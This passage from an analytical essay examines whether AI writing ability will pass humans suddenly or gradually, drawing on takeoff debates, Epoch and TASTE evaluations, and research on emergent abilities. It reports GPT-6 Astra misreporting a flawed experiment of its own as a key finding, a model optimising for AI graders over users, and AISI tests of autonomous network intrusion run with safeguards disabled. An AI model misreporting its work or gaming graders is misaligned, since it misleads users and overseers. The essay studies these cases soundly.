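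Yudkowsky's other main objection is that investment often goes to the wrong places. Companies were spending billions on software when a small team at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about how big a jump this was. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for faster computers and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years.

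AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years' progress as a substantial discontinuity, but the gains in Go came over several versions of the program. Christiano attributes them to how few people had worked on Go before. He also points out that programs passed the best humans only slightly early, and that most of the unexpected progress came after that. For writing, it therefore matters how much effort developers had already put in. They have invested enormously in language models as a whole, but may have put far less into literary quality than into programming.

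Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the discussion, thought Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from below human ability to above it in two hours if it was improving itself, or in a couple of years if progress was more like AlphaGo's. Christiano expected it to take roughly a couple of years. Their main disagreement was about how much the earlier systems would already have changed the world.

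Many of the classic arguments assume that a single system will acquire something like the full range of human abilities while the rest of the world remains much as it is today. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, found little support for this assumption. If abilities instead spread unevenly across many systems over several years, people will have had plenty of experience with strange and lopsided AI before any system has all of them. Language models have developed more like this. Even if a machine with every human ability might improve itself very quickly, this would not show that such a machine will appear suddenly.

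### Smooth curves and the abilities people care about

The argument most directly relevant to writing was about perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model with a loss of 2.30 has a perplexity of 10, so it is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The forecaster Matthew Barnett plotted the best results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. GPT-3 had astonished many people when OpenAI released it in 2020, but in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* (2021), an online discussion, Barnett put it only one or two years ahead of the trend.

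The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that the graph missed everything interesting about GPT-3. Gwern argued that nobody could have used it to predict the perplexity at which a model would start writing useful programs or learning a new task from a few examples, and that nobody could use it to predict the next ability or the value of a further fall in perplexity. Gwern dismissed AI Impacts' conclusions from the image-recognition trend as "sheer numerology".

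Yudkowsky called the gradualists' reasoning a "shell game" because, he said, they point to a smooth curve underlying abilities that jump, then predict that future abilities will be smooth. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replied that he was happy to predict benchmark scores, earnings or the number of jobs AI does, and that he was sceptical if Yudkowsky could not name any measurable quantity that would jump.

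Barnett found it a little suspicious that the quantities that changed smoothly were easy to measure and those that jumped were not. He admitted some exceptions, possibly including arithmetic, but expected them to be rare. He also had some evidence from a Google study in which people rated whether a chatbot's replies made sense and were specific. The ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell.

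This is useful evidence for gradual progress in writing because human readers gave the scores. But the scores measure whether replies make sense, which is a low standard. Linear improvement on that measure doesn't show how models will progress from competent essays to brilliant ones.

Another participant in the same discussion said that one could forecast when Go programs would pass human professionals by plotting the programs' Elo ratings and seeing where they meet a horizontal line at the professionals' level. The programs' wins against professionals might rise suddenly at that point, but anyone with the graph could predict it. We can't draw such a line for writing on a graph of perplexity, because nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to a great essayist. Gwern is therefore right that we can't predict from the loss curve alone when models will pass good writers. But we could predict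 it from a series of win rates against the same human authors, and if those rates rose smoothly, Yudkowsky's objection would be much weaker.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, since both expected most trends to continue for the next few years. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The fear that larger models would disappoint

In 2021 there was also doubt that larger models would improve much at all. The blogger nostalgebraist's post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts the usual projections of how loss falls with scale, but suggests that the abilities that matter might be "locked away" in the last small part of the loss, just above the level set by randomness in text that no model can predict. Models could then keep getting better at prediction without becoming noticeably more intelligent at any size a developer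 could afford. The post therefore rejects the enthusiasts' inference that, because GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, another affordable increase in scale should bring another clear gain in intelligence.

nostalgebraist and Gwern start from the same gap in knowledge, since neither thinks that loss reveals when an ability will arrive. Gwern takes this as a reason to expect surprises, while nostalgebraist takes it as a reason to doubt that anything much will happen.

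Later models improved more than nostalgebraist's pessimistic forecast predicted. GPT-4 was plainly more capable than GPT-3, and its successors have scored much higher still on Epoch AI's index. The important abilities evidently did not all depend on eliminating the last small part of the loss. But a growing share of the gains came from post-training and extra computation for each answer, so they don't cleanly show the effect of size. nostalgebraist's doubt about relying on size alone has held up better than the forecast.

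### A few years can still be sudden

The gradual view's weak point is that it compares progress only with earlier progress, while people and institutions change on their own timetables. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in an obscure journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the rate of growth is the same.

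Christiano himself expects AI to take years, not decades, to go from a fairly ordinary human level to the best human level on many tasks. A student might choose a journalism degree when models write worse than most reporters, and find by graduation that they write better than editors. Steady improvement could ruin the student's plans even if no single release was dramatic.

People may not respond in time even when they have early warnings. Yudkowsky gives the example of Covid, which spread in fairly predictable waves, yet governments did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they wanted. Small steps may even make people less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that a clear threshold, such as switching on a particle collider, gives people a moment to stop and check. When abilities rise slowly, researchers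 may take each step without a proper check. A publisher who would never accept a machine-written book might accept a machine-written outline, then a few chapters, then the whole manuscript.

Institutions can also create a jump by delaying their use of AI. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if AI researchers refuse to use AI in their work, or cannot, and then one day start using it. Similarly, if a court banned machine-written arguments for ten years and then lifted the ban, its lawyers might face opponents far better than themselves the next day, even if the models had improved smoothly during the ban.

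## The view that there is no single point of overtaking

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how long AI will take to go from below human ability to above it. A third group thinks this question has no answer as it stands, because ability with language is many abilities. A newspaper columnist has to find a subject, read about it, decide which sources to trust, choose a line of argument, foresee objections, write sentences people enjoy and cut the weak ones. A model may read faster than any columnist and still choose worse subjects than a trainee does. On this view, models will pass people in dozens of abilities at different times over many years, and have already done so in some, so there will be no single date when they pass writers in general.

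In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that hopeful and fearful forecasters alike treat AI as something like a separate species. They compared it instead to electricity and the internet, which people don't think of as overtaking humans. A single date of overtaking is easier to imagine for someone who pictures AI as one being that is catching up with us.

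People who expect gradual progress can treat writing ability as a single quantity that rises steadily, and expect a period in which models write about as well as a decent professional. The third group expects no such period, because it thinks that at every date models will be far better than the professional at some parts of the job and worse at others. This view is hard to refute because it allows for a sudden jump in any one ability, but some of its predictions can be checked. If abilities are separate, the ranking of models should change with the task, and a model's average over many tasks should be a poor guide to its performance on any one of them.

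### What "superhuman" could mean

Beating the world champion shows that a program is better at chess, regardless of the audience, but persuasion has no single test like this. A model might shift opinions that people hold loosely but not their firm convictions. It might persuade well after reading everything a listener has posted online, but do no better than a leaflet when it sends the same message to a million people. Some listeners will discount an argument once they learn that a machine wrote it. Others will say in a survey that they agree, then vote as they always have. Someone could therefore call a model superhuman at persuasion because it passed any one of these tests, even if it failed the rest.

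Essays raise the same difficulty, since one reader wants information and another wants to laugh. If a model matches a great essayist only when it writes a thousand drafts and an editor picks the best, it's also unclear whether the model has caught up, because the result depends partly on the editor's judgment.

Differences in taste can even rule out a ranking. Suppose three readers compare essays by a model and by two admired authors, Adams and Brown. One reader prefers the model to Adams and Adams to Brown. Another prefers Adams to Brown and Brown to the model. The third prefers Brown to the model and the model to Adams. The model then beats Adams, Adams beats Brown, and Brown beats the model, each by two readers to one. The model and both authors would get the same Elo rating, and it would be meaningless to ask whether the model is above or below the best authors.

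A program can match people on one part of a writing task before it matches them on another. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of five fields, reports that Google's PEGASUS reached human level at summarising documents in December 2019, and that its summaries were consistently grammatical. But a study from the same year found that between 8 and 30 percent of the summaries that such programs wrote in their own words were factually inconsistent with the original. Whether machines had caught up therefore depended on whether the reader wanted clear prose or needed to rely on the summary's accuracy.

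The term "superhuman" is still meaningful, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the task, the opponents, the judges and the conditions. For example, a series of formal debates against champions, judged by the same panel throughout, would give a definite date of overtaking, and one could then ask whether the models had overtaken the champions suddenly or gradually. The original question is therefore still valid, but it has to be asked separately for each set of conditions, and the answers may differ.

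### One model at several levels

A single model's levels of ability on different tasks can be far apart, as they are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the model's results on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, and on work that Epoch's own staff do.

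| Task | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | 98% |
| Slay the Spire, base difficulty | wins 98% of games |
| Epoch's own work | meets 65% of the requirements |
| Slay the Spire, hardest difficulty | wins 17% of games |

The best human players win an estimated 85 percent of games at the hardest setting. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Ethan Mollick describes this kind of unevenness by calling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

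Model rankings also depend on the task. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, but called it bad at software engineering.

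These differences are real, but a three-point gap is small when the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. On benchmarks of this kind, separate abilities tend to rise together. A model that leads in mathematics is usually near the front in programming too, so one index can describe both reasonably well. The gaps are much wider when people grade longer pieces of work.

### Epoch's test on its own work

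Epoch gave six models eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information given to a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the results against the requirements they set for their own staff. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

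In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, but warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

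One failure especially relevant to argument occurred in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That claim was wrong, though the sentences supporting it may have been perfectly good. A careful researcher would have asked whether the setup was at fault.

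*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own work, graded by hand, Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra averaged 65. Even within one office, there was more than one human level to pass, since two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

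On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may help explain the other failings, since a writer who can't see that someone else's version is better has no reason to discard a first draft.

The third group can fairly cite the 17-point gap as evidence, because someone forecasting from the index alone would have expected a tie. But the test has only eleven tasks, and when models get one attempt at each, as in October, a single bad result can lower a model's average by up to nine points. The test also measures models against one employer's pass mark, which most people would not reach either.

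The same figures also offer some support for the view that change will be sudden. Epoch published its two rounds less than a month apart, and the best average rose from 65 to 82. If the rounds are comparable, the new leader closed about half of the remaining gap to the employee standard, while OpenAI's newer model closed none of it.

### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more directly by asking whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a poor one. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, using questions based mostly on 93 real ones. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

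Estimated agreement between the researchers was only 53 percent before the discussions, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, it was 68 percent for judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77 percent of the time.

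The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs of proposals would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the model may have done no better than guessing. It more clearly fell short of the researchers' 77 percent, although that figure is rough. Baig and colleagues calculated it by drawing each proposal's score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. Where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent, but there were only 50 such pairs of proposals. Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

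Baig and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own. There were too few pairs to rank the models, but neither came close to the researchers.

TASTE cannot show that a model has surpassed people, because it defines the right answer as the one a researcher gave. A model with better judgement than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it. Carrying out the proposed projects and seeing which succeed would avoid this problem, but it would take months or years for each pair. Essays and novels present the same problem, because human readers' judgement is the only measure of their quality.

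### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how models do on verifiable tasks, such as proofs and programs, and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, did research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

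A plausible cause is that developers can automatically reward correct proofs, but not good essays. If another model grades the essays, training may teach the model to satisfy the grader rather than to write well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what it was supposed to do.

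There is good evidence that a gap exists, but less that it is growing. The rejected papers come from a first round of tests, so they can't show a trend, and the TASTE scores are too imprecise to show one. Fable's average on Epoch's tasks, many of which are open-ended, rose by 17 points.

Whether a computer can check the answer is also only part of the explanation. A win at Slay the Spire is easy to verify, yet the best model wins only 20 percent of games at the hardest setting. Programs are easy to test too, but software engineering was GPT-6.2 Astra's weak field in the ranking by Kan and colleagues. Long tasks with many dependent decisions may be hard for models whether or not anyone can check the result.

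### When the last ability arrives

Someone who expects a sudden jump can accept nearly all of this, since the argument from threshold abilities also assumes that progress is uneven. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* applies a similar argument to research. A model with better research taste picks better experiments and learns more from the same amount of computation, so taste multiplies the value of everything else that goes into research.

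Suppose a person takes twenty hours to write an essay, spending eighteen on reading, drafting and checking, and two on deciding what to argue and whether the draft succeeds. If a model does the first part in ten minutes, the essay takes two hours and ten minutes, about a ninth as long as before. If a later model can also do the second part in five minutes, the total falls to fifteen minutes. Output rises almost ninefold again, even though the later model reads and drafts no better than the earlier one.

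This would be a jump in the amount of finished writing. The essays would not have to be any better than the person's, so the jump would not take models past the best essayists unless the models' judgement also became better than an essayist's.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a similar case, the World Wide Web, which quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. Kapoor and colleagues would expect a slower change even after the last ability arrives, since they think how fast people and organisations adapt matters more than what the models can do.

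How suddenly models would improve depends on whether the same missing ability is holding them back on many tasks. The obvious candidate is the ability to judge their own work. Its absence would explain why models keep their first drafts, misread a faulty experiment and prefer their own reports to better ones. Training that supplied it could improve research, essays and debating speeches within one or two model releases. If models lack a different ability for each kind of work, they will improve at one kind at a time. That has been Epoch's experience so far. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when they asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information to be readable.

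## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

If models do poorly on many tasks because they lack one ability, how fast they improve will depend on whether that ability develops suddenly or gradually. Researchers can study this by giving the same tasks to models of different sizes. In 2022 some concluded that certain abilities appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Others replied that the apparent jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Which side is right about a given task depends largely on whether a nearly correct answer has any value.

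### The leaps of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of performance against size, the line for such an ability runs flat at the level of random guessing and then turns sharply upwards. Nobody who had tested only the small models could have extended the line correctly. Their examples include:

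| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Truthfully answering questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

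Later results on the last example cast doubt on some early explanations for why models failed at it. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, which failed with 62 billion parameters but succeeded with 540 billion.

Several of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. According to Quanta Magazine, models improved smoothly on most of these tasks as they grew but leapt on some. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) counts 137 emergent abilities in the lists that Wei and colleagues compiled. Because people drew up those lists by looking for leaps, the count doesn't measure how common leaps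 are.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data and differences in design explain this. They also mention a method of training models to follow instructions that at first helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more, though another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. So a developer can sometimes gain an "emergent" ability without building a larger model.

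### How scoring can create a leap

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) starts from the fact that pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow. The probability *p* of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

Now suppose a task needs *L* tokens, and the grader accepts only answers in which all of them are right. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of success is

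success = *p*^*L*

Mistakes are not really independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the formula reproduces the shape of the published leaps. For a task of 20 tokens it gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of mistakes | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 halves the number of mistakes but barely changes the share of flawless answers. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes three more mistakes and increases the share of flawless answers from 1 percent to 36 percent.

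GPT-3's addition results fit this account quite well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives its scores on three-digit sums as 1 percent with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and all of them must be right, the three models got about 22, 43 and 93 percent of digits right. The largest model is thirteen times the size of the middle one, and the graph shows no models between them. The share of correct digits rose by roughly 20 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 13 between the last two. By this rough measure, progress slowed a little over the range where scores on whole sums appear to leap.

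Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Their scores jumped with model size when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits someone would have to change to correct them. Short tests can also miss a low level of ability, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

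They then looked at BIG-bench, which uses 39 main scoring rules. Leaps appeared under at most five of them, and two rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the leaps identified by hand. One requires the answer to match a target text exactly. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model rates the right option highest and nothing otherwise. With two options, a model's score jumps from zero to one when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 49 to 51 percent.

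LaMDA's leaps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice scoring rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also produced leaps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They knew of no earlier reports of leaps in such networks.

The formula limits how sudden such a leap can be. To go from 1 percent to 82 percent on the 20-token task, a model has to make one-twentieth as many mistakes. If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, success rises from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and then 78 percent, which is rapid but includes several models with middling scores.

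### When every step has to be right

Counting correct digits is a fair way to measure whether a model is getting better at addition, but a poor way to decide whether to trust it with bookkeeping. A model that answers 9,555 when the sum is 5,555 gets three of the four digits right but is off by 4,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what it means to have mastered a task, which no formula can settle.

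Some arguments fail if any one step is wrong. A lawyer may need twenty steps to show that a contract is void, and the other side has to refute only one. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its arguments hold up 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, they hold up 82 percent of the time. A client, who cares whether the whole argument holds up, would be right to call that a big change, because a tool that usually failed now usually works. Yet the model's skill at each step rose by only four percentage points.

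So the leap in usefulness can be real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues most weaken the claim that nobody could see such leaps coming. Gwern complained that nobody could tell from the loss curve which ability would arrive next. If a task has countable steps, someone who measures mistakes per step has a much better chance of predicting the leap. The hard part is knowing how many steps there are and how often a mistake in one leads to a mistake in another. If a model rereads its argument and fixes half its errors, the result is the same as if it had made half as many.

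Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. They checked six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers was improving even in small models whose ordinary scores were no better than chance. But they called the scoring explanation "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also leapt on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer, not produce a long string of tokens. Researchers replied to that objection by using the Brier score, but later studies found that this does not always work.

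### Leaps that survive better scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. At intermediate points in training, they tested models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly only once the loss fell below a certain value. They conclude that continuous scoring cannot remove this tipping point, and propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

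A developer who knew the critical value could work out when the next model would reach it. But developers usually learn that value from the first model that passes it, so Gwern's complaint still applies.

The tipping point on MMLU may also be less impressive than it looks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that scores jump once a model has learned the multiple-choice format, which lets it show knowledge it may already have had. Berti and colleagues note that the humanities and social sciences showed the most emergence of all MMLU subjects, but this is weak evidence about writing ability because answering multiple-choice questions doesn't require writing.

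Other tasks show no clear pattern. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from pretraining loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance jumped, got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. These irregularities make it hard to predict future abilities from scaling curves, but only the jumps are evidence of sudden progress.

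Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments themselves. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one research group's data but followed a clean trend in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same collection of web text. The groups had formatted the questions differently and offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make predictions of performance reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, says that well-chosen scoring measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. It adds that loss tracks ability much more closely when the models have trained on the same data.

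### The same model, trained again

Almost all these graphs have only one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues asked what would happen if someone trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the examples.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden leap, although some seeds would have produced a smooth curve.

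The one real threshold was at three layers. Models with fewer never succeeded, and successes appeared abruptly at three, though this was well below the size at which most models succeeded. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, the loss on the worst token in each answer. On this evidence, pass-or-fail scoring did not create the leap, since a given model either has the method or lacks it.

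They found something similar in real language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of small models with public weights, reset the last layers to random values and retrained the models on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the models with half a billion parameters scored almost zero. At 10 percent, their scores split into two groups, and above 20 percent, all 80 did at least about as well as guessing. Models three times as large all reached that level at 10 percent. Much of the improvement in the models that happened to score higher was in giving a valid answer at all, which supports the point about the format.

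Their grammar experiment tested a skill closer to writing. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a shortcut based on word order. Most six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, but some followed the shortcut and scored zero. Three-layer models scored around 70 percent and applied neither rule consistently.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) attributes sudden gains in ability to the model learning which earlier tokens it needs to attend to for a task. The paper follows models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random seeds at each size. Abilities appear sharply, at points in training that vary with the seed.

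If this holds for much larger models, luck would influence who gets an ability first. Suppose each training run at the current size has a one-in-ten chance of producing it. If five companies each train one model, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one model will have the ability. If one does, the other four will probably lack it, and to the public that company's luck would look like exceptional skill. But the evidence comes from tiny models and partly retrained ones. Nobody has trained a frontier model eighty times to see how much the results vary, and a company whose model missed an important ability might be able to add it in post-training.

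### Freezing water and language models

Wei and colleagues compared emergence to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous, abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. Because several measures changed together, the jump is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them, and it suggests that something inside the model has reorganised. It does not suggest that the model has become much more useful.

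Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think most researchers on language models misuse the word "emergence". In their field, a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible. For example, an engineer can use a few quantities, such as mass and pressure, to predict how water flows without tracking billions of molecules. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden. To show it in a language model, researchers would have to look inside the model and find compact internal concepts that it uses to perform its tasks; a jump in a test score would not be enough.

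Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison with ice. Water freezes when one quantity, the temperature, changes, whereas the "scale" of a language model is a mixture of text and parameters that depend on each other in many ways. It also isn't clear that a model's abilities have distinct phases. They give an example that fits the argument from threshold abilities better than ice does. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes the final part, and then work at once. Its performance jumps, but they see no reason to call this emergence.

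This is a good correction to the vocabulary, and it removes one reason for expecting jumps, since the physics of phase transitions can't simply carry over to language models. But the jumps remain, and someone whose job depends on the unfinished program will care that it suddenly works, whatever complexity scientists call it. Krakauer and colleagues admit that nobody knows in advance which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which need a change in their internal organisation. They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". They compare language models to calculators, which have long beaten people at arithmetic without being intelligent, and a model could beat every columnist at writing in the same way.

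### A test that one model never passed

A recent result looks like a dramatic leap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks to test whether models can break into them without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these networks, in which AISI had planted no weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards against such use switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports eleven completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, because an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth, and twelve for GPT-6.2 Astra.

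A change from never succeeding to always succeeding is as sharp as possible, but the score counts only complete break-ins, so it leaves out partial progress. A model that fails every attempt may also still have a small chance of success. One that succeeds one time in twenty, on average, will fail twelve attempts in a row more than half the time.

Partial scores on related tests had risen earlier. AISI's previous network required 32 steps. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, half the total, but scored zero on the pass-or-fail measure because it never finished.

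*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tests. On one set of scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for Sol to 59 percent for Astra. On another set, it rose from 14 to 63 percent for easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent for hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. So Sol, which never passed AISI's test, already had a fair amount of the skill involved.

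That is still a large improvement for one release, though the pass-or-fail score made it look absolute. It also came while abilities were growing very fast. AISI measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

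### Essays without a pass mark

Most essays are judged more leniently than a break-in or a sum. A reader who comes to a weak paragraph in a good essay usually keeps reading, and one who dislikes the ending may still admire the rest. Readers' preferences therefore resemble a count of mistakes more than a count of flawless answers, so on Schaeffer's account, preference for models' essays should rise smoothly as models grow. Even in a debate, where judges must name a winner, a model's share of wins over many rounds can rise gradually.

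Longer works leave more room for fatal mistakes. Suppose a novel has ten times as many places to go badly wrong as a short story. If each generation of models makes half as many such mistakes as the last, novels will reach any given level of reliability a little over three generations after short stories. On these assumptions, novels will then improve at the same pace as short stories did, so length delays the rise in reliability without making it steeper.

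This covers only failures, and a great essay needs more than an absence of mistakes. In the seed experiments, the grammar rule appeared all at once in one training run and not at all in another. Something like taste might do the same, but that seems less plausible than for a single rule, because taste probably consists of many small skills, such as noticing that an example is stale or that a paragraph repeats the one before. If each skill appeared suddenly but at a different model size, readers would see steady improvement overall. Berti and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier work, where the total loss fell smoothly while scores on individual tasks jumped.

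Some researchers attribute most supposedly emergent abilities to one improvement, larger models' better learning from examples in the prompt. The ability to judge one's own drafts might similarly support many other abilities. But Krakauer and colleagues, in summarising the researchers' explanation, describe the improvement in learning from examples as predictable, so a shared cause need not appear suddenly.

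To test this directly, researchers could train models in the same way at many closely spaced sizes, have each write on the same subjects, and ask readers to compare the results blind. If readers' preferences stayed flat over a tenfold increase in size and then rose sharply, an all-or-nothing scoring rule could not explain the jump, and the evidence that writing ability improves suddenly would be much stronger. Researchers have come closest to this in studies of persuasion, which measure how far each model shifts people's opinions.

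## What memory and retrieval over large corpora add

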